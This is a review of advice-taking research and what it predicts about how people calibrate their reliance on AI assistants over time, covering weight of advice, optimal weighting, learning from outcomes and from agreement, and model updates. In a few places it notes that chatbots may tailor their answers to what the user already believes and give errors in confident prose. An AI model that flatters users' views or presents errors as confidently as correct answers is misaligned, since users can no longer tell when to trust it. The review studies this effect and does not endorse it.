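# What advice-taking research predicts about long-run human calibration with AI advisors

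## How advice taking is measured, and three meanings of calibration

Advice-taking research, a part of the psychology of judgment, studies how people use other people's answers. A patient who hears a second opinion, or a manager who reads a colleague's sales forecast, has to decide how far to revise their own view. Since the 1990s psychologists have studied this decision in the laboratory, where they know the right answer, control the quality of the advice and can measure how far people revise. AI systems now supply some of the advice people get, and researchers have run the same experiments with them. It is much less clear what those experiments predict about someone who consults an AI assistant for years. That person might come to rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants, or far too much, or too little.

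### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of this work uses one design, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge is the participant who receives advice and makes the final decision. The advisor supplies the second answer. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) count another person, a group or an algorithm as an advisor.

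Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe the basic steps. The judge estimates an unknown quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees the advisor's independent estimate and gives a final estimate, which may differ from the first. Some experiments add a fourth step, outcome feedback, in which the experimenter reveals the correct answer. Without this feedback, the judge cannot directly find out whether the advisor was accurate.

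Advice-taking experiments seldom use a live advisor. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, describes the usual substitutes. Experimenters either show the judge the answers of earlier participants or make up the advice. Making it up lets them decide how often the advisor agrees with the judge.

### Weight of advice

The standard measure is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

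weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, the advisor estimates 140, and the judge settles on 116. The judge's estimate moved 16 coins toward the advice out of a possible 40, so the weight on the advice is 16/40 = 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Average weights are usually well below 0.5. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting when the advice deserved more weight.

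The weight measures only how much the advice influenced the judge. The judge should have moved further if the jar holds 130 coins, but should have stayed put or moved the other way if it holds 90. To call a weight too low or too high, a researcher needs to know the optimal weight, which would make the final estimate most accurate. That depends on how good the advisor is compared with the judge.

The fraction is also undefined when the advisor happens to give the judge's own number, because the denominator is zero. This is a drawback, since agreement might make a judge more confident. Judges also sometimes move away from the advice, or past it. Woo writes the formula with absolute values, so a judge who starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and retreats to 84 scores 0.4, the same as a judge who moves toward the advice to 116. The signed version that Bailey and colleagues use gives −0.4 for the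 retreat. Moves like these are fairly rare (Woo puts the share of final estimates that land between the two numbers at about 95 percent), and researchers often set a cutoff and disregard them.

Averaging also raises problems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with AI advice, reports both an average of the weights from individual rounds and a single weight fitted to all rounds by least squares, and the two can differ. Suppose the coin judge, who moved 16 out of 40, had a second round in which the advice was only 2 away and the judge adopted it fully. The average of the two weights is 0.7, but a single weight fitted to both moves is about 0.4, because the fit counts the larger gap more heavily. An average can also describe almost nobody's behaviour. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick that Bednarik and Schultze summarise, judges chose one of the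 two estimates outright in close to half of the cases and averaged them in about a fifth.

### When there is no distance to measure

Calculating weight of advice requires an estimate the person made before seeing the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question has no such estimate, and asking for one later does not recover it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes work in which people who were shown advice and then asked for an independent opinion pushed their answers away from the advice.

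Asking for a first estimate also affects how people use advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had people estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's opinions, and prevented some of them from forming an estimate beforehand. Those people gave more accurate answers because they had no number of their own to favour. The standard design therefore probably creates some of the stubbornness it measures. Without first estimates, researchers can still compare people who saw advice with people who did not, or work out statistically how closely the final answers track the opinions shown.

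Choices between two answers pose a different problem, because the judge can only keep the first answer or switch. The crudest measure counts how often the final answer matches the advice, but this includes matches that would have happened without the advice. In one experiment in Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice*, participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, and a program adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 71 percent of the time. A simulated advisor with 80 percent accuracy would match their first answers on about 63 percent of trials, before any advice could influence them. So researchers count switches instead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of user studies with AI recommendations, takes only the questions on which the person's first answer and the AI's differ, and computes the share on which the person switches to the AI's answer.

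Counting switches misses judges who keep their answer but become more or less sure of it. Many experiments therefore measure confidence before and after the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested advice from several AIs, did so on a seven-point scale. Woo uses such ratings to calculate the advisor's influence, a measure adopted from Pescetelli and Yeung. It is the average change in confidence when the advisor agrees minus the average change when the advisor disagrees. If agreement raises confidence by 8 points and disagreement lowers it by 12, the influence is 8 − (−12) = 20 points. Unlike weight of advice, this measure can include trials on which the judge and advisor agree.

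Reliance is even harder to measure in conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older measures fail for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot may argue for both options or decline to recommend either. A user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion, which makes it unclear whether they relied on it. Over several turns, the chatbot also shapes how the user frames the question, and comparing the user's first and last answers can't isolate that effect. The paper proposes measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft, tracking what the user adopts at each turn, and recording whether users check sources.

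Much experimental work avoids this problem by keeping the older design, in which people answer before they see any advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had participants answer alone, read a language model's advice and answer again. It measured advice taking by weight of advice for estimates, and by whether participants kept or switched their answer for choices. Of the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected the person's own answer before showing the AI's. This order makes advice taking easy to measure, but people probably don't often use AI this way outside the laboratory.

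### Three things that calibration can mean

Calibrated reliance means following an advisor more when it is more likely to be right. When the judge gives an estimate, the weight of advice should rise and fall with the optimal weight. When the judge chooses between two answers, the informative questions are those where the advice differs from the judge's first answer, and these can end in four ways.

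| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The judge was right to switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The judge was right to stay |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Raees and Papangelis describe two rates, from Schemmer and colleagues, that summarise such a table. The first is how often judges switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge who always switches scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second. If a judge cannot tell good advice from bad, the two rates add up to about 100 percent, however willing the judge is to switch, so only a sum above 100 percent is evidence that the judge can tell them apart. Asking people how much they trust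 the AI cannot replace these rates, since a person can report high trust in a system that merely tends to agree with them.

Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct. Jaquiery's dots experiment was designed to make all participants about equally accurate, but they still differed considerably in how confident they said they were, so at least some of them must have been miscalibrated. Researchers can use the seven-point scales common in this literature to show that advice made people surer, but not that people became too sure, because a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. Someone can also be perfectly calibrated in this sense without having any idea which of their answers are wrong, for example if they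 are right 70 percent of the time and say "70 percent sure" for every question.

Independent accuracy is how accurate a person is without seeing any advice. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, point out that earlier research concentrated on the judgments people make after advice and neglected what they might learn from it. Yet the judge–advisor design collects an unaided answer at the start of every trial, and a series of these first estimates would show whether the person is getting better or worse. A stricter check is a withdrawal test, in which the experimenter takes the AI away after a period of use and measures how well people do alone.

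A person can have one of these abilities without the others. In the calorie experiments of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people without a first estimate were more accurate but less confident. In an invented example, Dana, a bookkeeper, has used an AI assistant for three years. Of every 100 tax questions she handles, 80 concern national rules, and the assistant gets 68 of those right. The other 20 concern local levies, where it is usually wrong. Dana has noticed this, so she ignores it on those questions and uses the council's rate tables, which gets her 12 right answers. Her reliance is well calibrated, because she follows the assistant only where it is more accurate than she is. But she is certain of all 100 answers, and 20 of them are wrong. When the assistant is down, she gets only 38 of the 80 national questions right. Researchers who recorded only her final answers would find 80 correct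 with the assistant and 50 without it, and would count her as a success.

### From a short experiment to years of use

Dana's habits took three years to form, but most of the evidence comes from brief encounters. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of advice published between 2006 and 2020, and 81.8 percent of them used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, people decide within minutes, using advice from an anonymous peer with whom they have no past or future relationship, and collect any bonus straight afterwards. The field studies in the review follow real working relationships, but they typically ask professionals to recall whom they consulted, so they don't record a first estimate or measure the weight given to the advice. The newer research on AI also lacks evidence about long-term relationships. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated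 the AI, and they call the development of reliance over time under-explored. Chatbots became popular in their current form in about 2022, so their earliest regular users have used them for roughly four years.

Laboratory advisors and AI assistants can also differ in how often they err, not only in how long people use them. A laboratory advisor is often a peer of about the judge's own ability, or a simulation that errs often. One of Jaquiery's simulated advisors was right 60 percent of the time, so in a practice block of 60 trials it would make about 24 errors for the judge to learn from. Over the same 60 trials, an assistant that is wrong once in fifty answers would make about one error, perhaps none. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the errors of more capable systems are harder to spot.

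Fluency makes this worse, because a chatbot gives reasons in the same confident prose whether it is right or wrong, while laboratory advice is usually just a number or a choice. The chatbot may also adapt to what the user already seems to believe, and its agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement from an advisor who answered independently.

Breadth matters because an experiment normally uses one task, so what a judge learns about the advisor applies to the next trial. People use the same assistant for spreadsheets, medical symptoms and disputes with a landlord, and a good record in one of these areas may be weak evidence of how well it will do in another.

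Constant access to an AI assistant changes when people ask for advice. In most advice experiments, participants can't choose whether to receive advice, and they usually get it after giving their own answer. A user at home can ask the assistant without attempting the question first. A user who always does this gets no practice and never produces the unaided answers that would reveal a decline in skill.

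Finally, a simulated advisor usually keeps the accuracy the experimenter gave it, while AI companies replace their models, sometimes several times a year. A user who had learned exactly when to follow the old version may trust the new one too much on some questions and too little on others. This is calibration drift, a change over time in the gap between reliance or confidence and actual accuracy. Here it happens even though the user has not changed. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers tell users about changes to a model, so that users know when to revise their expectations.

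## How much weight advice deserves, and how its quality can be learned

In single-round experiments, judges move about 39 percent of the way toward advice on average. That weight works well with some advisors and badly with others, because the best weight depends on how large the judge's and advisor's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Judges seldom know any of this at the start. They have to learn it from the correct answers, if someone reveals them, or from how often the advisor agrees with them.

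### The optimal weight

Suppose the judge and the advisor estimate the same quantity, and neither has a tendency to go too high or too low. Let σj be the typical size of the judge's error and σa the typical size of the advisor's (strictly, the standard deviations). Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if the judge's miss on a question gives no clue to the advisor's, and 1 if the misses rise and fall in perfect step. A judge who puts weight w on the advice mixes the two errors in the same proportions as the two estimates, so the average squared error of the final estimate is

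(1 − w)²σj² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσjσa

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is the optimal weight:

w* = (σj² − ρσjσa) / (σj² + σa² − 2ρσjσa)

*Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) traces the formula to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining economic forecasts. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, in which the judge's typical error is always 10. The last column gives the result for a judge who always uses a weight of 0.39.

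| Advisor's typical error | Correlation of errors | Optimal weight | Typical error at the optimal weight | Typical error at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.47 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.00 | 7.27 |

The judge's stubbornness raises the typical error by about 2 percent when the advisor is equally good, a difference hardly anyone would notice, but by 43 percent when the advisor is independent and twice as precise. In the second case, the judge would do better to simply copy the advice, which would give a typical error of 5.

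The extra error grows so fast because using a weight w instead of the optimal weight w* adds (w − w*)² times the variance of the difference between the two estimates. The judge's weight is off by 0.11 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, which makes the squared term about fourteen times as large. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They show that a person's benefit from AI advice equals a perfect user's benefit minus a penalty for the distance between their answers. In the second case, a perfect user would cut the average squared error from 100 to 20, and the judge with the 0.39 habit loses 21 of those 80 points.

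In the third case, the formula gives the judge's own opinion no weight. A model that Amin and colleagues use explains why. It treats each estimate as the average of many small, equally noisy cues. If the judge has 10 cues, and the advisor has 40 that include the judge's 10, the advisor's typical error is half the judge's and the errors correlate at exactly 0.5. The judge's opinion then adds nothing, because the advisor's estimate already includes all of the judge's cues.

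The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that when the two are equally accurate, the optimal weight is one half whatever the correlation. A higher correlation instead shrinks the gain from combining. Two people with typical errors of 10 can reduce their error to 7.07 by averaging if their errors are independent, but only to 8.66 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 9.75 if it is 0.9.

The optimal weight can exceed 1. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that it stays strictly between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. In the third case that ratio is 0.5, equal to the correlation. If the correlation rose to 0.7, the optimal weight would be about 1.18, and the judge ought to move past the advice, away from their own first estimate. Doing this in practice would be rash, because it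 requires a good estimate of the correlation. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that, for highly correlated forecasts of similar accuracy, keeping the weight between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but greatly reduces the variance.

### What happens when the judge gets the weight wrong

A real judge can only guess the quantities in the formula. Bednarik and Schultze modelled a judge who weights the two estimates by how accurate each seems, but misjudges the ratio of their error variances by some factor. They assumed that the errors were independent. In this model, a judge who gives advice the habitual weight of 0.39 acts as if the advisor's error variance were about 1.6 times their own. With a peer, the true ratio is 1, so the judge overrates their own relative accuracy only modestly. With the advisor who is twice as precise,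 the true ratio is a quarter, so the judge is off by a factor of more than six.

Bednarik and Schultze compared this kind of weighting with two simpler strategies: averaging the two estimates every time, or picking whichever seems better. Weighting works fairly well even when the judge misjudges relative accuracy. If the judge's error is one and a half times the advisor's, for example, weighting still beats averaging when the judge misestimates that ratio by 50 percent in either direction. Averaging does best when the two differ little in ability or the judge can't tell how much they differ. Picking one estimate does best only when one of the two is far better and the judge knows which one but badly underestimates the gap.

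Picking one estimate can also produce a much larger error than weighting both. The judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 believes that the advisor is the less accurate of the two. A judge who picks and holds the same belief would keep their own first estimate and have a typical error of 10, compared with 6.40 for the judge who weights. Simple averaging would have reduced the error to 5.59.

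Forecasters have faced a related problem for decades. They can calculate optimal weights from long records of past errors, yet these weights often do worse than a plain average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) still treats this "forecast combination puzzle" as an open problem. Claeskens and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the weight being an estimate. Uncertainty about the weight adds error, which in the simplest case equals the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the estimated weight can easily be further from the true optimum than one half is.

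For a judge with a single advisor, the best weight is hard to learn mainly when the two are about equally accurate, and in that case simple averaging does almost as well. Suppose a judge with a typical error of 10 learns the correct answer each time and calculates the weight by regression. Suppose also that their errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, and that neither's accuracy changes. If the advisor's typical error is 5, the calculated weight does better on average than simple averaging after about four outcomes. If the advisor's typical error is 9, this takes about 90 outcomes, and even knowing the best weight exactly would improve on simple averaging by only about half a percent.

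Forecasters also usually do better by ignoring correlations when they set weights, since they estimate correlations poorly. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, reports this result from large comparisons. In the third case above, a judge who ignored the correlation would use a weight of 0.8 instead of 1 and have a typical error of 5.29 instead of 5.00, which is only slightly worse. But the judge would also believe that the typical error was 4.47, so ignoring the correlation here distorts the judge's confidence more than their reliance on the advice.

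Advice can make people less accurate and more confident even when it contains no errors beyond those in their own evidence. Amin and colleagues study one way this happens, called correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they know when both draw on the same evidence. If a judge has 20 cues and an advisor has only 10 of those same cues, the advice deserves no weight. A judge who thinks the advice is independent gives it a weight of one third and so counts ten of the cues twice. The judge's typical error rises from 10 to 10.5, but the judge believes it has fallen to 8.2.

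In their model, advice that mostly repeats what the person already knows does this kind of harm until the AI is good enough for its new information to outweigh the double counting. With very high overlap, the new information never outweighs it, and it is better to leave the decision to either the person or the AI alone. They also argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI systems become more accurate, if the systems keep drawing on the same sorts of sources.

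### Learning from outcomes

The most direct way to learn how good an advisor is, is to keep score. Suppose a judge finds out the correct answer to every question and counts how often the advisor had it right. Luck moves the count around, so two advisors with different accuracy may have the same record for a while. A common rule of thumb treats a difference as visible once it is twice the standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck shifts the observed score. If d is the gap between two possible accuracies and a is the accuracy halfway between them, the number of outcomes needed is roughly

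4 × a(1 − a) / d²

A judge needs about 50 outcomes to tell whether an advisor is right 90 percent or 80 percent of the time, and about 600 to tell 99 percent from 98 percent. Both figures assume that the questions are equally hard, that the advisor's errors are independent, and that the judge forgets nothing. Even under these assumptions, a judge who sets the cutoff halfway between the two accuracies will misclassify the advisor about one time in six. Comparing two advisors by their separate records takes about twice as many outcomes from each.

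The two samples, 50 answers and 600, contain similar numbers of errors. Over 50 answers, advisors who are right 90 and 80 percent of the time make about 5 and 10 errors. Over 600 answers, advisors who are right 99 and 98 percent of the time make about 6 and 12. In both pairs the worse advisor errs twice as often, but the judge has to see a handful of errors to notice the difference, and a very accurate advisor rarely makes one. Someone who checks one of an assistant's answers each day would need about twenty months to collect 600 outcomes, and would need separate records for subjects in which the assistant's accuracy differs.

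Some useful lessons can be learned faster. A judge who knows that they are right 70 percent of the time could distinguish an advisor who is right 98 percent of the time from one who is no better than the judge after about seven outcomes. Outcome feedback should therefore quickly correct gross under-reliance on a much better advisor. It helps much less with finding the few answers that advisor gets wrong, or with noticing that its error rate has doubled.

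A judge who sees outcomes can also correct errors that no weighting of the advice can fix. Clements describes a reanalysis of an example from Bates and Granger, in which two simple models forecast utility output, one tending too low and the other too high. The better model alone had a sum of squared errors of 84.4. Combining the two reduced it to 78.8, but correcting the better model for its own average past error, without using the other model, reduced it to 77.0. Liu and Vasnev found something similar in monthly forecasts of air travel. Averaging two forecasts cut the mean squared error from 188 to 150, and adding half of the previous month's combined error cut it to 103. This kind of correction depends on learning the result soon. In their data on professional economic forecasters, the benefit had largely vanished for forecasts four quarters ahead.

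### An advisor that changes

All of these sample sizes are for an advisor that stays the same. If the advisor may change, the judge has to decide how much of its record to keep.

Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time until an update lowers its accuracy to 80 percent. One user judges it by the last 50 outcomes and another by the last 200. Before the update, the first user's estimate is typically off by about 4 points by chance, and the second user's by about 2. Fifty outcomes after the update, the first user's estimate averages 80 percent, which is correct. The second user's still averages 87.5 percent, because three quarters of those outcomes came from the old version. The shorter record reflects the update sooner, but it also varies more by chance, so the first user will have seen improvements and declines that never happened while the assistant's accuracy was stable.

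Forecasters face the same choice when they weight forecasts by recent performance. They can use only recent errors or gradually discount older ones. *Forecast combinations* reports that both methods suit changing conditions, but make the weights noisier and work quite poorly if conditions are stable. Even a skilled judge can't avoid this tradeoff, because three errors in a row look the same whether the advisor has got worse or been unlucky.

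Knowing when an advisor changed helps the judge, who can keep the whole old record until that date and then discard it, but the judge still needs just as long a new record. If a company replaces its model every six months, a user who checks one answer a day gets about 180 outcomes per version. That is plenty to distinguish 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent, but far too few to distinguish 99 percent from 98.

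### Learning from agreement

Judges often never learn the correct answer, or learn it too late to use it. They can still estimate an advisor's accuracy from how often the advisor agrees with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) explains why this is sound, though it may seem circular. If the judge and the advisor make unrelated errors, their answers coincide because both track the truth, so a more accurate advisor will agree with the judge more often.

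For questions with two possible answers the relation is exact. Let p be the judge's accuracy and q the advisor's. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability pq if their errors are independent, or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the two gives

agreement rate = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, an advisor with 90 percent accuracy will agree with the judge on 66 percent of questions, and an advisor with 60 percent accuracy will agree on 54 percent. The judge can therefore rank the two advisors without ever seeing a correct answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use the same relation and note that an imperfect judge who treats the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy will rate a good advisor too low. In this example, the 90 percent advisor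 would seem to be right only 66 percent of the time.

Some evidence for the principle comes from outside the psychology laboratory. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) tested it on diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, geopolitical forecasts and general-knowledge questions. People whose decisions resembled those of others tended to be more accurate. A judge with one advisor has a harder task, because this method compares each person with many others.

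Judges learn slowly from agreement, though. The formula multiplies the gap in accuracy by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 for this judge, so a 30-point gap becomes a 12-point gap in agreement. By the two-standard-error rule, the judge needs about 67 questions to tell these two advisors apart, compared with about 8 with outcome feedback. Telling 90 percent accuracy from 80 takes nearly 600 questions instead of 50, and telling 99 from 98 takes about 53,000, more than any user will answer.

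If the judge is guessing (p = 0.5), the term containing q disappears. Every advisor then agrees with the judge half the time, regardless of accuracy, so agreement gives the judge no information about the advisor's quality.

A judge can learn an advisor's quality faster by paying attention to their own confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people count disagreement more heavily against an advisor when they feel sure of their own answer. Suppose the judge's overall accuracy is 70 percent because half the questions are easy ones they get right 90 percent of the time and the other half are pure guesses. On the easy questions, the advisor with 90 percent accuracy agrees with the judge 82 percent of the time, and the one with 60 percent accuracy agrees 58 percent of the time. The judge can tell the two advisors apart after about 15 easy questions, or about 30 questions in all. This works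 only if the judge knows which questions are easy, which requires some degree of confidence calibration.

Overconfidence also distorts the inference. Suppose the judge is right 70 percent of the time but believes it is 90. If the judge sees 66 percent agreement and reasons correctly from that false belief, they will conclude that the advisor is right only 70 percent of the time. An overconfident person can therefore underrate an excellent advisor for years.

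### When the judge's answers are no longer independent

The formula fails if the judge's answers come from the advisor. Suppose the same judge copies the advisor on 80 percent of questions and answers the other 20 percent independently, with the same 70 percent accuracy. The two always agree on the copied answers, and the formula still gives their rate of agreement on the rest. The 90 percent advisor then agrees with the judge on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.66, or about 93 percent, of questions, and the 60 percent advisor on about 91 percent.

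Both advisors now look excellent. Their accuracy differs by 30 points, but their agreement rates now differ by only about 2, and a judge relying on the overall rate would need about 500 questions to detect that difference. With the worse advisor, the judge's own accuracy has dropped from 70 percent to 62, but the judge can see only frequent agreement in the record.

A judge who remembers which answers were copied can set them aside and use only the independent ones. Pasted answers are easy to remember as copied, but a judge who learned the subject from the assistant, or read its explanation before forming a view, may sincerely feel that the answer is their own. Jaquiery and Yeung note that the inference also fails if the advisor tailors its answers to the judge's beliefs.

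Even a judge who has never seen the advice may make the same errors as the advisor, because people and AI systems can find the same questions hard. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that agreement will lead a judge to overrate any advisor who shares the judge's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines decisions from ten datasets, covering medical diagnosis, deepfakes, online reviews and other tasks, in which people had judged cases without AI advice. When the AI was right and one unaided person was wrong, a second unaided person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person gave the right answer only 47 percent of the time. The AI's errors evidently fell on cases that people also tend to get wrong, so agreement on those cases is poor evidence that either is right.

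Even imperfect independence improved accuracy considerably in that study. Berger and colleagues used the recorded decisions to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Some of that advantage must come from the second person's extra work, since 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a tiebreaker. The procedure was less accurate than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all involving spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people judged those reviews correctly only 51 percent of the time, so the tiebreaker's accuracy was close to chance.

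Without outcome feedback, judges have to check the advisor against their own independent judgment, which can become less accurate. If a judge's unaided accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent, they would agree with the 90 percent advisor on 58 percent of questions and with the 60 percent advisor on 52 percent. The judge would then need to answer about 275 questions independently, instead of 67, to tell the two advisors apart. People who have stopped answering independently and lost some skill will find it hard to notice that they have come to rely too much on the advisor, because they would need that skill to notice.

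## Experiments with a single round of advice

In most advice-taking experiments, the judge gets one piece of advice on each question and never learns the correct answer. Even if a session includes dozens of questions, the judge has little chance to find out how good the advisor is. These experiments therefore mostly show how people treat advice from a source they have little experience with, which is roughly the situation of someone trying a new AI assistant.

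### The average weight of advice

The average of 39 percent comes from Bailey and colleagues, who combined 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Each result is the average weight given to advice in one condition of an experiment. These averages vary a great deal, and sampling error accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. The rest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the true average is probably below 23 percent or above 55 percent in roughly a third of conditions.

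The experimenter's description of the advisor had the clearest effect on the weight. Judges moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description suggested low quality (a novice, for instance), 37 percent when it was neutral (usually another participant) and 48 percent when it suggested high quality (an expert, or the average of several people). Studies that found low weights may be missing from the literature, so the table also gives figures corrected for this. The last column uses the formula for the optimal weight, assuming independent errors, to give the ratio of the advisor's typical error to the judge's at which the uncorrected weight would be best.

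| Description of the advisor | Average weight | Corrected weight | Error ratio that would justify the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.04 |

On average, then, people treat even an expert as slightly less accurate than themselves. The weights also span a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.48. An advisor with half the judge's typical error should get a weight of 0.8, and one with double the judge's error should get 0.2. A judge who stays within the narrower range will underweight very good advisors, with the loss of accuracy calculated earlier, and overweight very bad ones. It is less clear whether people distinguish low-quality advisors from neutral ones. Bailey and colleagues find a small difference in their statistical model (p = 0.037) but treat the two weights as the same in their discussion.

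They found no effect of the judge's age, gender or national culture, though hardly any of the studies included children or people over 65. Paying judges for accuracy seemed to matter when examined alone, but had no unique effect once the model included the advisor's description and the type of question. It also made no difference whether the advice was optional or came from more than one advisor, but very few studies had examined either. The paper also concludes that the actual accuracy of the advice had no unique effect, but this is weakly supported because only 35 percent of the results could be coded for accuracy and the joint model left accuracy out.

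When the description was neutral, judges moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts.

### Distance, knowledge and accuracy

People discount advice to different degrees. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the years of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them other students' estimates. In the first experiment, a computer drew the advice at random from a pool of earlier answers, which were about as accurate as the participants' own. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. Those who had been more accurate than the median before seeing any advice gave it 0.20, and the rest gave it 0.33, so people had some idea of how much they knew.

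The second experiment varied the distance between the advice and the participant's estimate, with averages of 24, 50 and 94 years. The more knowledgeable half of participants gave the advice less weight as the distance grew (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17). The less knowledgeable half showed no clear trend (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). Both patterns may be sensible. If two dates are 94 years apart, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a participant who knows the period has better grounds for suspecting the advisor.

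*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six further experiments on how distance affects the use of advice. But when Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed data from that work, the relation was curved, with judges discounting advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Close advice gives the judge little reason to move, but it may still make the judge more confident, which the weight of advice doesn't measure.

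Advice made Yaniv's participants more accurate even though they discounted it. In the first experiment their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the optimal weight on advice, which averaged 0.44. If participants had given advice 0.17 more weight on every question, enough to reach that average, their error would have fallen by only another 3 to 6 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the theory that any weight near one half does almost equally well when the advisor is about as accurate as the person being advised.

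In the third experiment, the computer generated advice by shifting the participant's estimate up or down by a fixed number of years, so the advice contained no independent knowledge. Half of it pointed away from the truth. The average error hardly changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4. Participants gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed toward the truth. For example, when the advice was at the middle distance from their estimates, the more knowledgeable half of participants gave it a weight of 0.33 if it pointed toward the truth and 0.23 if it pointed away. Even without feedback, people can partly tell good advice from bad, presumably because some of it fits other things they remember.

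### Choosing instead of averaging

An average weight of 0.27 means that judges moved about a quarter of the way toward the advice on average, but the weights Yaniv's participants used varied widely. They gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less on 58 percent of questions and 0.7 or more on 22 percent. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that judges averaged the two estimates only about a fifth of the time, and argued that people often try to pick the better one instead. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports that judges in those experiments and three other studies kept their own estimate 25 to 60 percent of the time and adopted the advice outright 2 to 13 percent of the time.

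Two groups with the same average weight can therefore differ in accuracy. Suppose the judge and the advisor each have a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent. In the first group, every judge moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice on every question and ends up with a typical error of 7.6. In the second, judges keep their own estimate half the time, adopt the advice 10 percent of the time and average the two the other 40 percent. Their average weight is also 0.3, but if they cannot tell which estimate is better, their typical error is 8.9.

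A judge who always chose the better of the two estimates would also beat one who always averaged them, with a typical error of 6.0 compared with 7.1. But judges would have to identify the better estimate about 89 percent of the time just to match averaging, if they are as likely to succeed when the two errors are similar as when they are very different.

The largest analysis of these strategies, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. It uses a model that splits each revision into two steps. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and a judge who compromises then chooses how far to move. Compromise was the most common choice overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. However, choices varied widely across studies and participants, and in some studies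 judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Soll and Larrick, because the two use different categories. In the two-step model, any weight strictly between 0 and 1 is a compromise, so a judge who moves 5 percent of the way counts as compromising even though the final estimate is nearly the original one. The model does help explain why an average changes. If people move further toward experts than toward novices, the average weight alone can't show whether fewer people ignore the expert or the same people make bigger compromises.

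### When people give advice too much weight

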